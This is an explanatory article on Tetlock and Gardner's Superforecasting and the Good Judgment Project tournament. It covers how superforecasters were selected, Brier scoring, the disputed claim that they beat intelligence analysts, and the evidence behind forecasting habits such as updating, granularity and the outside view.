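# Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting (2015) and how it popularized the term "superforecaster"

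## The forecasting tournament and the definition of a superforecaster

*Superforecasting: The Art and Science of Prediction* is a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner about people who forecast world events unusually well. Crown published it in September 2015. The forecasters were volunteers in a contest funded by the US intelligence community. Tetlock, who narrates the book in the first person, led the Good Judgment Project (GJP), the research team that recruited and studied them. The team called its best volunteers superforecasters. In the strict sense, a superforecaster is someone whom the GJP ranked in the top 2% of its forecasters for accuracy in a year of the contest. The word has since become a trademark, and also a loose compliment for anyone who forecasts very well.

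### Expert Political Judgment and the IARPA tournament

Tetlock had already spent years scoring predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 29,000 of them from 284 specialists, on matters such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. The specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models, but some did better than others. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many, using labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog economist might blame every failure on government interference, while a fox would consider several explanations for each case. The foxes predicted more accurately and scored lower on need for closure, a measure of how strongly a person wants a settled answer.

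Popular accounts reduced Tetlock's 2005 study to a joke about experts and dart-throwing chimpanzees, or to the claim that experts did no better than "dilettantes". Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, examined the second claim in the discussion of their *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They found that Tetlock's dilettantes were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. Tetlock defines the word only in the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The study is therefore evidence that specialising adds little to forecasting accuracy among highly educated people. It has almost no bearing on gifted amateurs, because nobody had yet looked for any.

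Tetlock's earlier study also gave its specialists little reason to excel. He had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation, so no one won or lost in public. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with the contest that followed, which rewarded people for performing as well as they could.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran that contest from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to the same events, and each could recruit forecasters and combine their answers however it liked. One early question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the contest covered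 more than 500 events over the four years, and the GJP's volunteers alone made over a million forecasts. The GJP won by a wide margin each year. IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the GJP. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) show in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the volunteers were a select group before any ranking began. All 2,246 who started the first year had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Those who answered enough questions received $150 at the end of the year, regardless of accuracy.

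The GJP's winning entry pooled many people's forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with better records and less to stale forecasts, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step forecasters call extremizing. The rationale is that when many people lean the same way on partly different evidence, their combined evidence justifies a more confident forecast than their average. Tetlock and colleagues credit better statistics with a 35% gain over plain averaging, compared with roughly 10% each for recruitment, training, and working in teams or markets.

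### The Brier score

IARPA judged accuracy by the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. An outcome that occurs counts as 1, and one that does not occur counts as 0. Mellers and colleagues take the case of a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance, and so gives a 10% chance to its not happening. If the event happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

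and if it does not happen, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Some writers halve the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1, which turns the earlier results of 0.02 and 1.62 into 0.01 and 0.81.

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is 2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²], which is smallest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. For someone who believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 100% raises it to 0.60. The GJP averaged each person's scores over days as well as questions, so volunteers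 did better if they got close to the answer early and revised promptly when the news changed.

A low score depends on two abilities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who said 20% every morning would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters did better than the other groups on both measures, and attributed much of the advantage to resolution. The superforecasters were still slightly overconfident.

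### Sixty people in five teams

In its first year, the GJP randomly assigned volunteers to twelve conditions, which combined three training options (none, scenario training, or probability training) with four ways of working. Some people forecast alone, and others worked alone but could see the spread of everyone else's forecasts. The rest either joined a team or traded in a prediction market, where the price of a bet on an event serves as its probability. At the end of the year, the researchers put the five most accurate people from each condition into five elite teams of twelve. They promoted the top 2% at the end of each later year.

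"Top 2%" is a slightly rough description of that first group, since its sixty members were closer to 2.7% of the people who started the year. Because the researchers took five from every condition, a few of the sixty may also have scored worse than people who just missed the cut in a stronger condition.

There is nothing rough about what the sixty did next. Mellers and colleagues give average Brier scores for the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

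| Group in Year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A forecaster who put 55% on the right answer to every yes-or-no question would score about 0.40, and one who put 65% on it would score about 0.25. By a question's last week, the trained teams' scores were equivalent to putting 72% on the right answer, and the superforecasters' scores to putting 81% on it. The superforecasters also scored better in the first week than the trained teams did in the middle two.

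The design cannot fully show how much of the sixty's success was due to talent, because several things changed for them at once. They had been the best forecasters of the previous year, and they now had eleven teammates of the same standard and a flattering title. They also worked much harder than everyone else. They made 7.8 predictions per question and answered 95 questions on average, compared with 1.6 and 61 for members of ordinary teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and put questions to their teammates. Comparing them with trained teams controls for the usual benefit of being on a team, but not for the added benefit of working with other top forecasters.

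The GJP could have made the missing comparison by randomly choosing half of its 120 best forecasters to promote and leaving the rest where they were. Instead, it promoted all sixty of the forecasters it chose, which made sense for a group trying to win. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged part of the gap in 2014, when they listed as open questions how well the "supers" would have done without the label and how well ordinary forecasters would have done with an encouraging one. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". That seems right, but the data do not show how much discovery and creation each contributed.

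### Luck, skill and the 2% line

In any contest with two thousand entrants, some of the winners will have been lucky. Before the second-year results came in, the GJP informally asked experts how its elite teams would do, and their answers contradicted one another. One pessimist replied, "Expect nothing. Your lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean."

People with the highest scores on a measure that mixes skill with chance have probably had good luck as well as ability. Their luck does not carry over, so their later scores tend to fall toward the average, an effect called regression to the mean. If forecasting were all luck, the sixty top forecasters would have fallen back to the average in the second year, and only about 2% of them would have finished in the top 2% again. If it involved both skill and luck, they should have fallen part of the way.

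Mellers, Stone and colleagues report that superforecasters as a group showed no regression to the mean two years in a row. Tetlock and Gardner write in the book that, across all the forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also report that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. AI Impacts cites both figures in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

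Luck alone cannot produce numbers like these, but the two figures don't match as well as they seem to. If scores followed a bell curve and nothing changed between years, a correlation of 0.65 would leave only about a quarter of one year's top 2% in the top 2% the next year, far below the 70%. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, so this calculation is only a guide. The most likely explanation for the gap is that promotion itself helped the people promoted, because good teammates and extra effort made up for the luck they lost. If so, the 0.65 is the better measure of how stable individual forecasting ability is, because the 70% partly reflects the effect of the elite teams. Even the 0.65 must include work habits as well as insight, since a volunteer who updates forecasts diligently one year will probably do so the next.

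Persistent skill does not show that superforecasters are a distinct group. In his Slate Star Codex review of *Superforecasting*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote, "Two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent." He accepted that their skill was real and had no objection to studying them, but he objected to the suggestion that Tetlock had discovered that 2% of people are superforecasters, as if they were a separate category like left-handers. Evidence for such a category would be a gap or second peak in the distribution of scores near the cut-off, and Alexander saw no evidence of either.

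The objection is correct, because a rule that takes the top five people from each of twelve conditions yields sixty superforecasters whatever their scores. Persistent performance doesn't make them a distinct kind of forecaster, just as persistent height doesn't make the tallest 2% of a school year a distinct kind of pupil. The 2% cutoff was a practical choice about how many elite teams to fill, and the forecasters just below it were presumably very similar to those just above it. Comparisons between superforecasters and everyone else are still informative, as are comparisons between tall and short people.

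### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. It seems to have first appeared in print on 1 November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts". Alexander repeats it in his review as a plain fact about the CIA.

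People usually cite in support an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. Goldstein's team used 139 questions from the tournament's third year to compare the GJP's most accurate pooling method with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, on which analysts with access to classified information traded. The GJP's method, "All Surveys Logit", weighted forecasters by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile and then extremized the result. It was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

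That pool drew on the GJP's survey forecasters in general, with a few dozen superforecasters among thousands of others. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two officers of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, conceded this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They write that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that the GJP had no superforecaster market in the third year to compare with the analysts' market. Mellers and other GJP researchers had already confused the two groups in a 2017 paper, which cites Goldstein's study as showing that superforecasters beat analysts by roughly 30%. Leech and Yagudin made the same mistake in the first version of their review and corrected it in March 2022, after a commenter objected and Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

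Their main criticism still holds after the correction. Goldstein's comparison varied both the people and the method of combining their forecasts. The GJP used an elaborate algorithm, which the researchers picked as the best of about twenty after the results were in (several others came within 2% of it). The analysts used a market, apparently with thin trading. When Leech and Yagudin compared the two groups using markets for both, the GJP's forecasters and the analysts performed about equally well. A plain average of the GJP's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, they estimated the amateurs' lead in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. Tetlock and colleagues' estimate that better statistics gave a 35% improvement over simple averaging also suggests that the method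 mattered. The algorithm could account for most of the famous gap, though no one has tested this by running the analysts' forecasts through it.

It is also unclear whom the analysts' market represented. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that its users were a small, self-selected part of the analytic workforce, and perhaps better than average at this sort of task. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, raised the opposite worry in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review. He suggested that analysts may have been forecasting outside their expertise, such as a specialist on the Horn of Africa guessing at the price of the rouble. The GJP's result is still not trivial, because the properly pooled forecasts of unpaid or barely paid amateurs with internet access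 were at least competitive with those of professionals with secret sources. But the popular version credits a few exceptional individuals with a result that came from statistically combining the forecasts of a crowd.

The source of Ignatius's figure remains unknown. He cannot have taken it from Goldstein's finished results, since fewer than a fifth of those 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. Ruhl says someone leaked early results to Ignatius, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wonder whether they came from the second year.

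### The word before the book

Ignatius wrote "top forecasters", but the GJP was already using livelier terms. In an invitation to join its third season, which began in August 2013, the project described gathering its most talented people into "super teams"; Good Authority's *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3* preserves the text. Mellers and colleagues wrote "superforecasters" as one word, in quotation marks, and joked about the "exalted title" in a paper that the journal received in June 2013 and accepted in revised form the following January. Tetlock and colleagues, also in 2014, used "super forecasters", "super-forecaster" and plain "supers".

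Journalists took up the term before its spelling had settled. An NPR story about the project brought in at least one volunteer for the fourth season, Mary Pat Campbell, who described the experience to fellow actuaries in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (July 2015). In 2014 the economist Tim Harford offered readers advice under the heading "How to be a superforecaster". The GJP's papers used the word for a rank that researchers awarded after a year of scoring, but Harford, a year before the book, was already using it for something a reader might try to become.

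## Four habits of superforecasters and the evidence for them

Tetlock and Gardner describe the typical superforecaster as cautious, humble, open-minded, curious, self-critical, comfortable with numbers and doubtful that anything is fated to happen. In their account, superforecasters step back from first impressions, combine several points of view, state their forecasts as finely graded probabilities and change them when the facts change. They also believe they can improve, and they have the grit to keep trying.

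Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the evidence for the research group AI Impacts, found it hard to tell how much of this came from data and how much from Tetlock's interviews. Researchers have studied open-mindedness, updating and the use of precise numbers at length, but have barely tested breaking questions into parts.

### Active open-mindedness

Active open-mindedness is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. The book's closest thing to a slogan is that beliefs are "hypotheses to be tested, not treasures to be protected". The GJP measured the trait by asking volunteers to rate seven statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One was that people should consider evidence that goes against their beliefs. Another was that changing your mind is a sign of weakness, and agreeing with it lowered a volunteer's score.

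*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) compared these ratings with the accuracy of 743 volunteers over the tournament's first two years. It left out the superforecasters, who worked under different conditions, but including them gave the same results. The table shows how the ratings correlated with Brier scores. A negative number means that people with more of the quality were more accurate. The figures for updating and deliberation come from a summary of the same study in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify good forecasters.

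| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | −0.49 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | −0.10 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 1% for open-mindedness, 5% for intelligence and 24% for updating. In a later IARPA tournament, Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation for open-mindedness of −0.15 among volunteers and zero among the paid online workers who took part in the second season. Volunteers who called themselves foxes did not do significantly better than self-described hedgehogs, although that distinction was central to Tetlock's 2005 book.

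Part of the problem is that the average volunteer scored 5.9 out of 7 and nobody scored below 4, so the researchers were comparing people who strongly approved of open-mindedness with people who mildly approved of it. Approving of open-mindedness is also different from practising it. Karvetski and colleagues, whose results Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, examined the reasons forecasters wrote for their predictions. Those who weighed opposing considerations were more accurate, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.28 in two studies. Open-mindedness may matter more than the questionnaire suggests, even though the questionnaire is a poor way to identify superforecasters.

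Tetlock and Gardner make a much bolder claim about a related trait, the commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself. They call it "perpetual beta", after software that its makers never regard as finished. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib in October 2015, they say it is the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster, "roughly three times as powerful a predictor as its closest rival, intelligence". Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim but found none, and he found no definition of the trait precise enough to measure. He wrote to Tetlock but had not received a reply when he published.

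The multiple depends on which published correlations are compared and how. The correlation for updating (−0.49) is a little over twice that for intelligence (−0.22), or five times if both are squared. It is about three times that for the cognitive reflection test (−0.15), a short quiz in which the obvious answers are wrong. In a later GJP sample of people who forecast alone, the correlations for updating (−0.32) and intelligence (−0.27) were nearly equal. The updating figures measure how often people revised their forecasts, not their commitment to self-improvement. In the same later sample, people who rated themselves as more conscientious forecast slightly worse. The evidence supports the importance of frequent updating, but the "three times" figure has no known source.

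### Fermi estimation

Fermi estimation, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, means breaking a hard question into smaller ones, estimating an answer to each and combining the results. Tetlock and Gardner illustrate it with a tournament question about Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who died in 2004. In 2012 investigators exhumed his body to test it for polonium-210, a radioactive poison, and IARPA asked whether at least one of the tests would come back positive.

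Bill Flack, the superforecaster whose reasoning the book follows, began by asking what would have to be true for a test to come back positive. People may be tempted to answer an easier question instead, whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate Arafat, because they already have opinions about that and can give a confident yes or no without thinking about the test.

For a positive test, traces of polonium must have survived. Polonium-210 loses half its radioactivity every 138 days, so after eight years less than one part in two million remains. The polonium must also have reached the body. Israeli agents or a Palestinian rival could have poisoned Arafat, or someone could have contaminated the remains later to incriminate Israel. More than one laboratory was testing samples, and a single positive result would be enough.

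As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to an Israeli poisoning with polonium, 10% to a poisoning by someone else and 5% to later contamination, for a total of 40%. If the polonium is there, the chance that at least one laboratory finds it might be 80%, and 80% of 40% is 32%. If it is not there, natural radioactivity might still produce a positive result 5% of the time, and 5% of the remaining 60% adds 3 points. The forecast is therefore 35%, and a teammate who disagrees can say which number they think is wrong.

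A Swiss team reported elevated polonium in November 2013. The allowance for natural radioactivity mattered because French investigators attributed the polonium they found to the natural environment. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the test result correctly and still been wrong about whether there had been a murder.

Hardly anyone has tested whether breaking questions into parts makes forecasters more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than forty measures that might identify good forecasters, from over twenty papers, and none records whether a person does this. AI Impacts ranked fifteen practices by importance and strength of evidence combined, and put this one, "Fermi-izing", thirteenth. There is good reason to expect the method to help, since it exposes hidden assumptions and lets errors in different parts partly cancel. But forecasters will underestimate an event's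 probability if they overlook one way it could happen, or if they multiply the probabilities of a long chain of steps as if the steps were independent when success at one makes the next more likely.

### Belief updating

Belief updating means revising a probability as new evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, gives the right size for the revision. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a president will resign this month, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then the president cancels a foreign trip, and the forecaster judges this twice as likely if a resignation is coming as if it is not. The odds double to 2 to 4, so the new probability is one in three:

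(0.20 × 2) / (0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.33

According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters seldom do this calculation. Their example is Tim Minto, a software engineer from Vancouver and one of the most accurate forecasters in the project. Minto thought he had a better intuitive feel for the theorem than most people but probably couldn't write it down from memory. On a question about the number of Syrian refugees, he revised his forecast many times, usually by a small amount. Tetlock and Gardner care more about the theorem's central idea, that a belief should move towards the truth in proportion to the weight of the evidence.

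Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, tested whether good forecasters behave like Minto. They studied 515 GJP volunteers who worked alone on 481 questions over four years. On average, the volunteers made two forecasts per question, an initial one and one revision, and changed their estimates by 20 percentage points when they revised. A separate group of 175 superforecasters, working in their elite teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points.

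The researchers measured each volunteer's updating on a random half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half, to avoid explaining accuracy by behaviour on the same questions. Volunteers who made small, frequent revisions averaged a Brier score of 0.29 on the 0-to-2 scale, while those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43. Re-entering the same number, which Atanasov and colleagues counted separately, was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

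Frequent updates and small updates were associated with different strengths. Forecasters who updated often started out no more accurate than others but ended up much more accurate. They also read more news through the project's website, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Those who updated in small steps made better first forecasts and scored higher on tests of reasoning, without visibly working harder. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov compared the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and the small-step updaters to the hare. The best forecasters made frequent, small updates.

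Good forecasters made small revisions because they had started close to the right answer, so a bad forecaster who copies their small revisions will take longer to reach it. Atanasov and colleagues tested the effect of revision size by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger than it was. Shrinking the revisions by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made them 0.3% better. About 65% of the volunteers would have gained from larger revisions.

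The advice to update often has stronger support, but the tournament's daily scoring exaggerates its general value, because an outdated forecast kept hurting the forecaster's score until he or she changed it. Someone who has to give one forecast on one day can't benefit from updating in this way. The link between updating frequency and accuracy was also weaker among superforecasters and not statistically significant. Someone who already makes five forecasts per question may gain little from a sixth.

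### Granularity

Granularity is how finely a forecaster distinguishes between probabilities. A granular forecaster might say 62% where someone else would say "likely". Tetlock and Gardner argue that superforecasters' fine distinctions are informative, because rounding their forecasts makes the forecasts less accurate. This is their reply to sceptics who object that politics is too messy for such numbers to mean anything.

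In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 GJP forecasts by 1,832 people. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. Three bins correspond roughly to low, medium and high confidence. Seven equal bins match one set of official guidelines for US intelligence analysts, and a 2015 version uses seven unequal bins, with narrow ones for the most extreme probabilities.

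| Rounding | All forecasters, mean (median) loss | Superforecasters, mean (median) loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal bins (2015) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |

Superforecasters lose far more than other people, but the means overstate how much they lose on a typical question. Their scores were often close to zero, so even a small added error is a large percentage increase. On the halved Brier scale that Friedman and colleagues use, when events happen with probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

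*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The *p*(1 − *p*) term is unavoidable uncertainty, and (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for giving the wrong number. For events that happen 97% of the time, a forecaster who says 97% scores 0.029 on average. With three bins, the forecast becomes 83% and the score rises to 0.048, which is nearly two thirds worse. For events that happen 62% of the time, rounding the forecast to 60% raises the score from 0.2356 to 0.2360, a negligible difference.

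When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' forecasts to seven equal bins, those in the outermost bins became 86% worse on average, while those near 50% became only 2% worse. Most of the benefit of granularity therefore comes from distinctions near 0% and 100%, such as 97% versus 90%, rather than near 50%. This explains why the 2015 official scale reduces accuracy so little. It still uses words, but it separates "almost certain" from "very likely".

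Tetlock and Gardner write that superforecasters lost accuracy even when Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%, whereas ordinary forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest 20%. Friedman and colleagues' results do not support the 5% figure. They looked for the smallest number of bins at which each person's loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable, and the average for superforecasters was 11.3. That is close to rounding to the nearest 10%, which allows eleven answers. Kokotajlo had repeated the 5% figure for AI Impacts and changed it to 10% after a reader questioned it.

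The finer digits may still be useful. The test was deliberately conservative, and rounding to the nearest 5% moves a forecast by at most 2.5 points. This adds no more than about 0.0006 to the expected score, which is hard to detect even in a very large dataset. Some superforecasters also distinguished many more than eleven levels of probability.

Tetlock and Gardner also report that people who forecast in single percentage points were more accurate than people who used multiples of five, who were more accurate than those who used multiples of ten. This does not show that writing 62% instead of 60% makes someone a better forecaster. About three quarters of forecasts in Friedman's data were multiples of five. After accounting for accuracy, the researchers found that people who avoided round numbers were no better than others at drawing reliable distinctions between probabilities. Education,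 numeracy and thinking style did not help predict that ability either, but training and teamwork did.

### Less noise, or better habits?

In 2021 Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers offered a different account of the superforecasters' advantage in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into three sources. Bias is a consistent lean, such as always overestimating the chance of change. Lack of information means missing clues that bear on the outcome. Noise is random variation unrelated to the outcome, as when the same person reads the same news and says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. They found that the superforecasters' advantage came more from having less noise than from having less bias or better information.

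The formula for the expected score shows why noise worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose the right answer is 70%. A forecaster who says 50% half the time and 90% the other half is right on average but has an expected score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 expected for someone with the same knowledge who always says 70%.

Lower noise could also explain some of the patterns that look like separate habits. If the last digit of an ordinary forecaster's estimate is mostly random, rounding it away doesn't reduce accuracy, but rounding a steadier forecaster's estimate discards information. Noise also makes revisions larger, so steadier forecasters will appear to update in small steps whether or not they intend to. The habits can still be useful, since someone who checks several lines of reasoning before settling on a number will probably be less noisy. But the superforecasters' advantage may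 come more from consistency than from the insight that the book's stories emphasise.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. An organisation can still use it to decide which forecasters to listen to, since it can pick frequent updaters without knowing why they are accurate. But people who want to improve need to know what causes accuracy, and Atanasov and Himmelstein say their findings are less relevant to them for this reason. Frequent updaters may be accurate because they update, or because they follow the news closely and so have more reasons to update.

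The GJP assigned its training at random, and trained forecasters made revisions 12% smaller than untrained ones did, although the training materials never told them to make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that this change accounts for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy. That estimate depends on statistical assumptions, because the researchers randomised the training but not the size of revisions.

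## The Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters

*Superforecasting* ends with an appendix of advice, "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters". There are eleven of them. In plain words, they are:

1. Spend effort on questions where it is likely to pay off.
2. Break a hard problem into smaller ones (Fermi estimation).
3. Balance the outside view of a problem against the inside view.
4. React neither too little nor too much to new evidence (belief updating).
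5. Look for causes that push in opposite directions.
6. Distinguish as many degrees of doubt as the problem allows, and no more (granularity).
7. Balance caution against decisiveness.
8. Look for the errors behind your mistakes, but beware of hindsight.
9. Bring out the best in other people, and let them bring out the best in you.
10. Practise, and keep score.
11. Don't treat the commandments as commandments.

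For the last commandment, Tetlock and Gardner quote the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought binding rules were impossible because no two cases are exactly alike. Three of the other commandments begin "Strike the right balance" without explaining where the balance lies, so a reader who overreacts to news gets the same instruction as one who ignores it. Tetlock and Gardner say that readers must learn through practice, just as nobody can learn to ride a bicycle by reading a physics textbook. Forecasters have to score their own predictions to find out which way they tend to err.

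### The outside view and the Renzetti family

The outside view starts from how often similar things have happened, while the inside view starts from the details of the case. The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the book's example, which Bryan Caplan quotes in Econlib's *outside first* (2015), the task is to estimate how likely an imaginary family called the Renzettis is to have a pet. They live in a small house, the father is a bookkeeper, and they have a young son.

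It is tempting to start with the boy, who might want a dog, or the house, which has little room for one. A superforecaster would first look up the share of American households that own a pet, which Tetlock and Gardner put at about 62%. The details then move that number up or down. If a forecaster thinks the child adds 8 points and the small house takes away 5, the answer is 65%. (These adjustments are invented.)

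The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who began with the cramped house might start at 30%, add 8 points for the child and stop at 38%, even though the family is the same. Tetlock gave another example in Actuarial Review's *Are Actuaries Superforecasting Material?*. Asked at a wedding whether the marriage will last, a superforecaster first looks up the divorce rate for similar couples, then adjusts the estimate if the groom is a "psychopathic philanderer".

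Choosing the comparison group is often the hard part. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, apply the method to the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Eight of the world's 194 countries, or about 4%, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the rate to 13%, and counting only the Middle East raises it to 17%. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the inside view justified a much higher figure than any of these. But a forecaster who had started at 17% would have needed very good evidence to reach the near-certainty that President Bush took from his intelligence agencies.

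Caplan goes further than the book and suggests that most people would forecast better if they ignored the news and relied on base rates alone. That may be good advice for people who overreact to headlines, but it is hard to reconcile with the GJP's finding that the volunteers who revised their forecasts most often were the most accurate.

### Opposed causes, post-mortems and teams

Looking for opposed causes means building the case against one's own forecast. Tetlock and Gardner suggest that a dove, who believes threats of force never bring peace, and a hawk, who believes appeasement never works, should each list in advance the signs that would move them towards the other's position. Arguing against one's own forecast can help even someone working alone. In a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, they report research in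 which people assumed their first estimate was wrong, considered why, and made another. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy almost as much as adding a second person's estimate.

*Superforecasting* advises forecasters to balance caution and decisiveness. A forecaster who always stays near 50% is never badly wrong but is no help to anyone, while one who rushes to 95% will sometimes be badly wrong. Forecasters who correct only their latest mistake can end up making the opposite one. For example, an agency that has just missed an attack may issue too many warnings, then stop issuing them after a few false alarms.

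A post-mortem is a review of why a forecast was right or wrong. Bill Flack, the superforecaster who worked on the Arafat question, did one after wrongly predicting that Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, would not visit the Yasukuni shrine in 2013. The shrine honours Japan's war dead, including war criminals, and official visits provoke protests from China and South Korea. In comments quoted by Actuarial Review, Flack said he thought he had answered a different question, whether he would have gone if he were prime minister. Tetlock and Gardner recommend reviewing successes as well, since two errors can cancel out and produce a correct forecast.

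Memory is unreliable in these reviews. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he asked them in 1992 and 1993 to recall their answers, they overstated them by an average of 31 percentage points. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. Writing down a numerical forecast makes this kind of self-deception much harder.

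Tetlock and Gardner's advice on teamwork is to understand opponents' arguments well enough to restate them to the opponents' satisfaction, and to disagree without being disagreeable. In the GJP's randomised comparison, teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone by the end of the first year. This is good evidence for joining a team, but weaker evidence for the particular manners Tetlock and Gardner recommend, because the experiment did not test them separately.

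### Can the advice be taught?

Good Judgment, the company Tetlock co-founded, advertises the commandments as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. The main evidence is Chang and colleagues' study of the GJP's training. Tetlock and Gardner write that the training covered basic concepts summarised in the commandments and improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

The GJP randomly assigned its volunteers to training or to a control group, and people who returned for another year usually stayed in the same group. The training never took more than an hour. In the second year the GJP merged its probability and scenario courses. From the third year it called the training CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym for six principles of probabilistic reasoning and four of political reasoning.

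Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained volunteers who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year. The trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years of the tournament. The abstract gives a gain of 6 to 11%, although the detailed results show 12% in the second year. The gains in the two CHAMPS KNOW years were 6% and 7%. The benefit is hard to dismiss because it appeared every year, although leaving out people who answered few questions could bias the comparison if training affected who kept going.

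The training took only about an hour, and the gain was small. In the first year, training lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.38, which is like putting 56% instead of 54% on the right answer to every yes-or-no question. That is not nearly enough to turn an average volunteer into a superforecaster. Still, Commoncog's *how the superforecasters do it* repeats the book's quotation from Aaron Brown, then chief risk manager at the investment firm AQR, who thought a lasting 10% edge could separate someone who makes a living from someone who keeps going broke.

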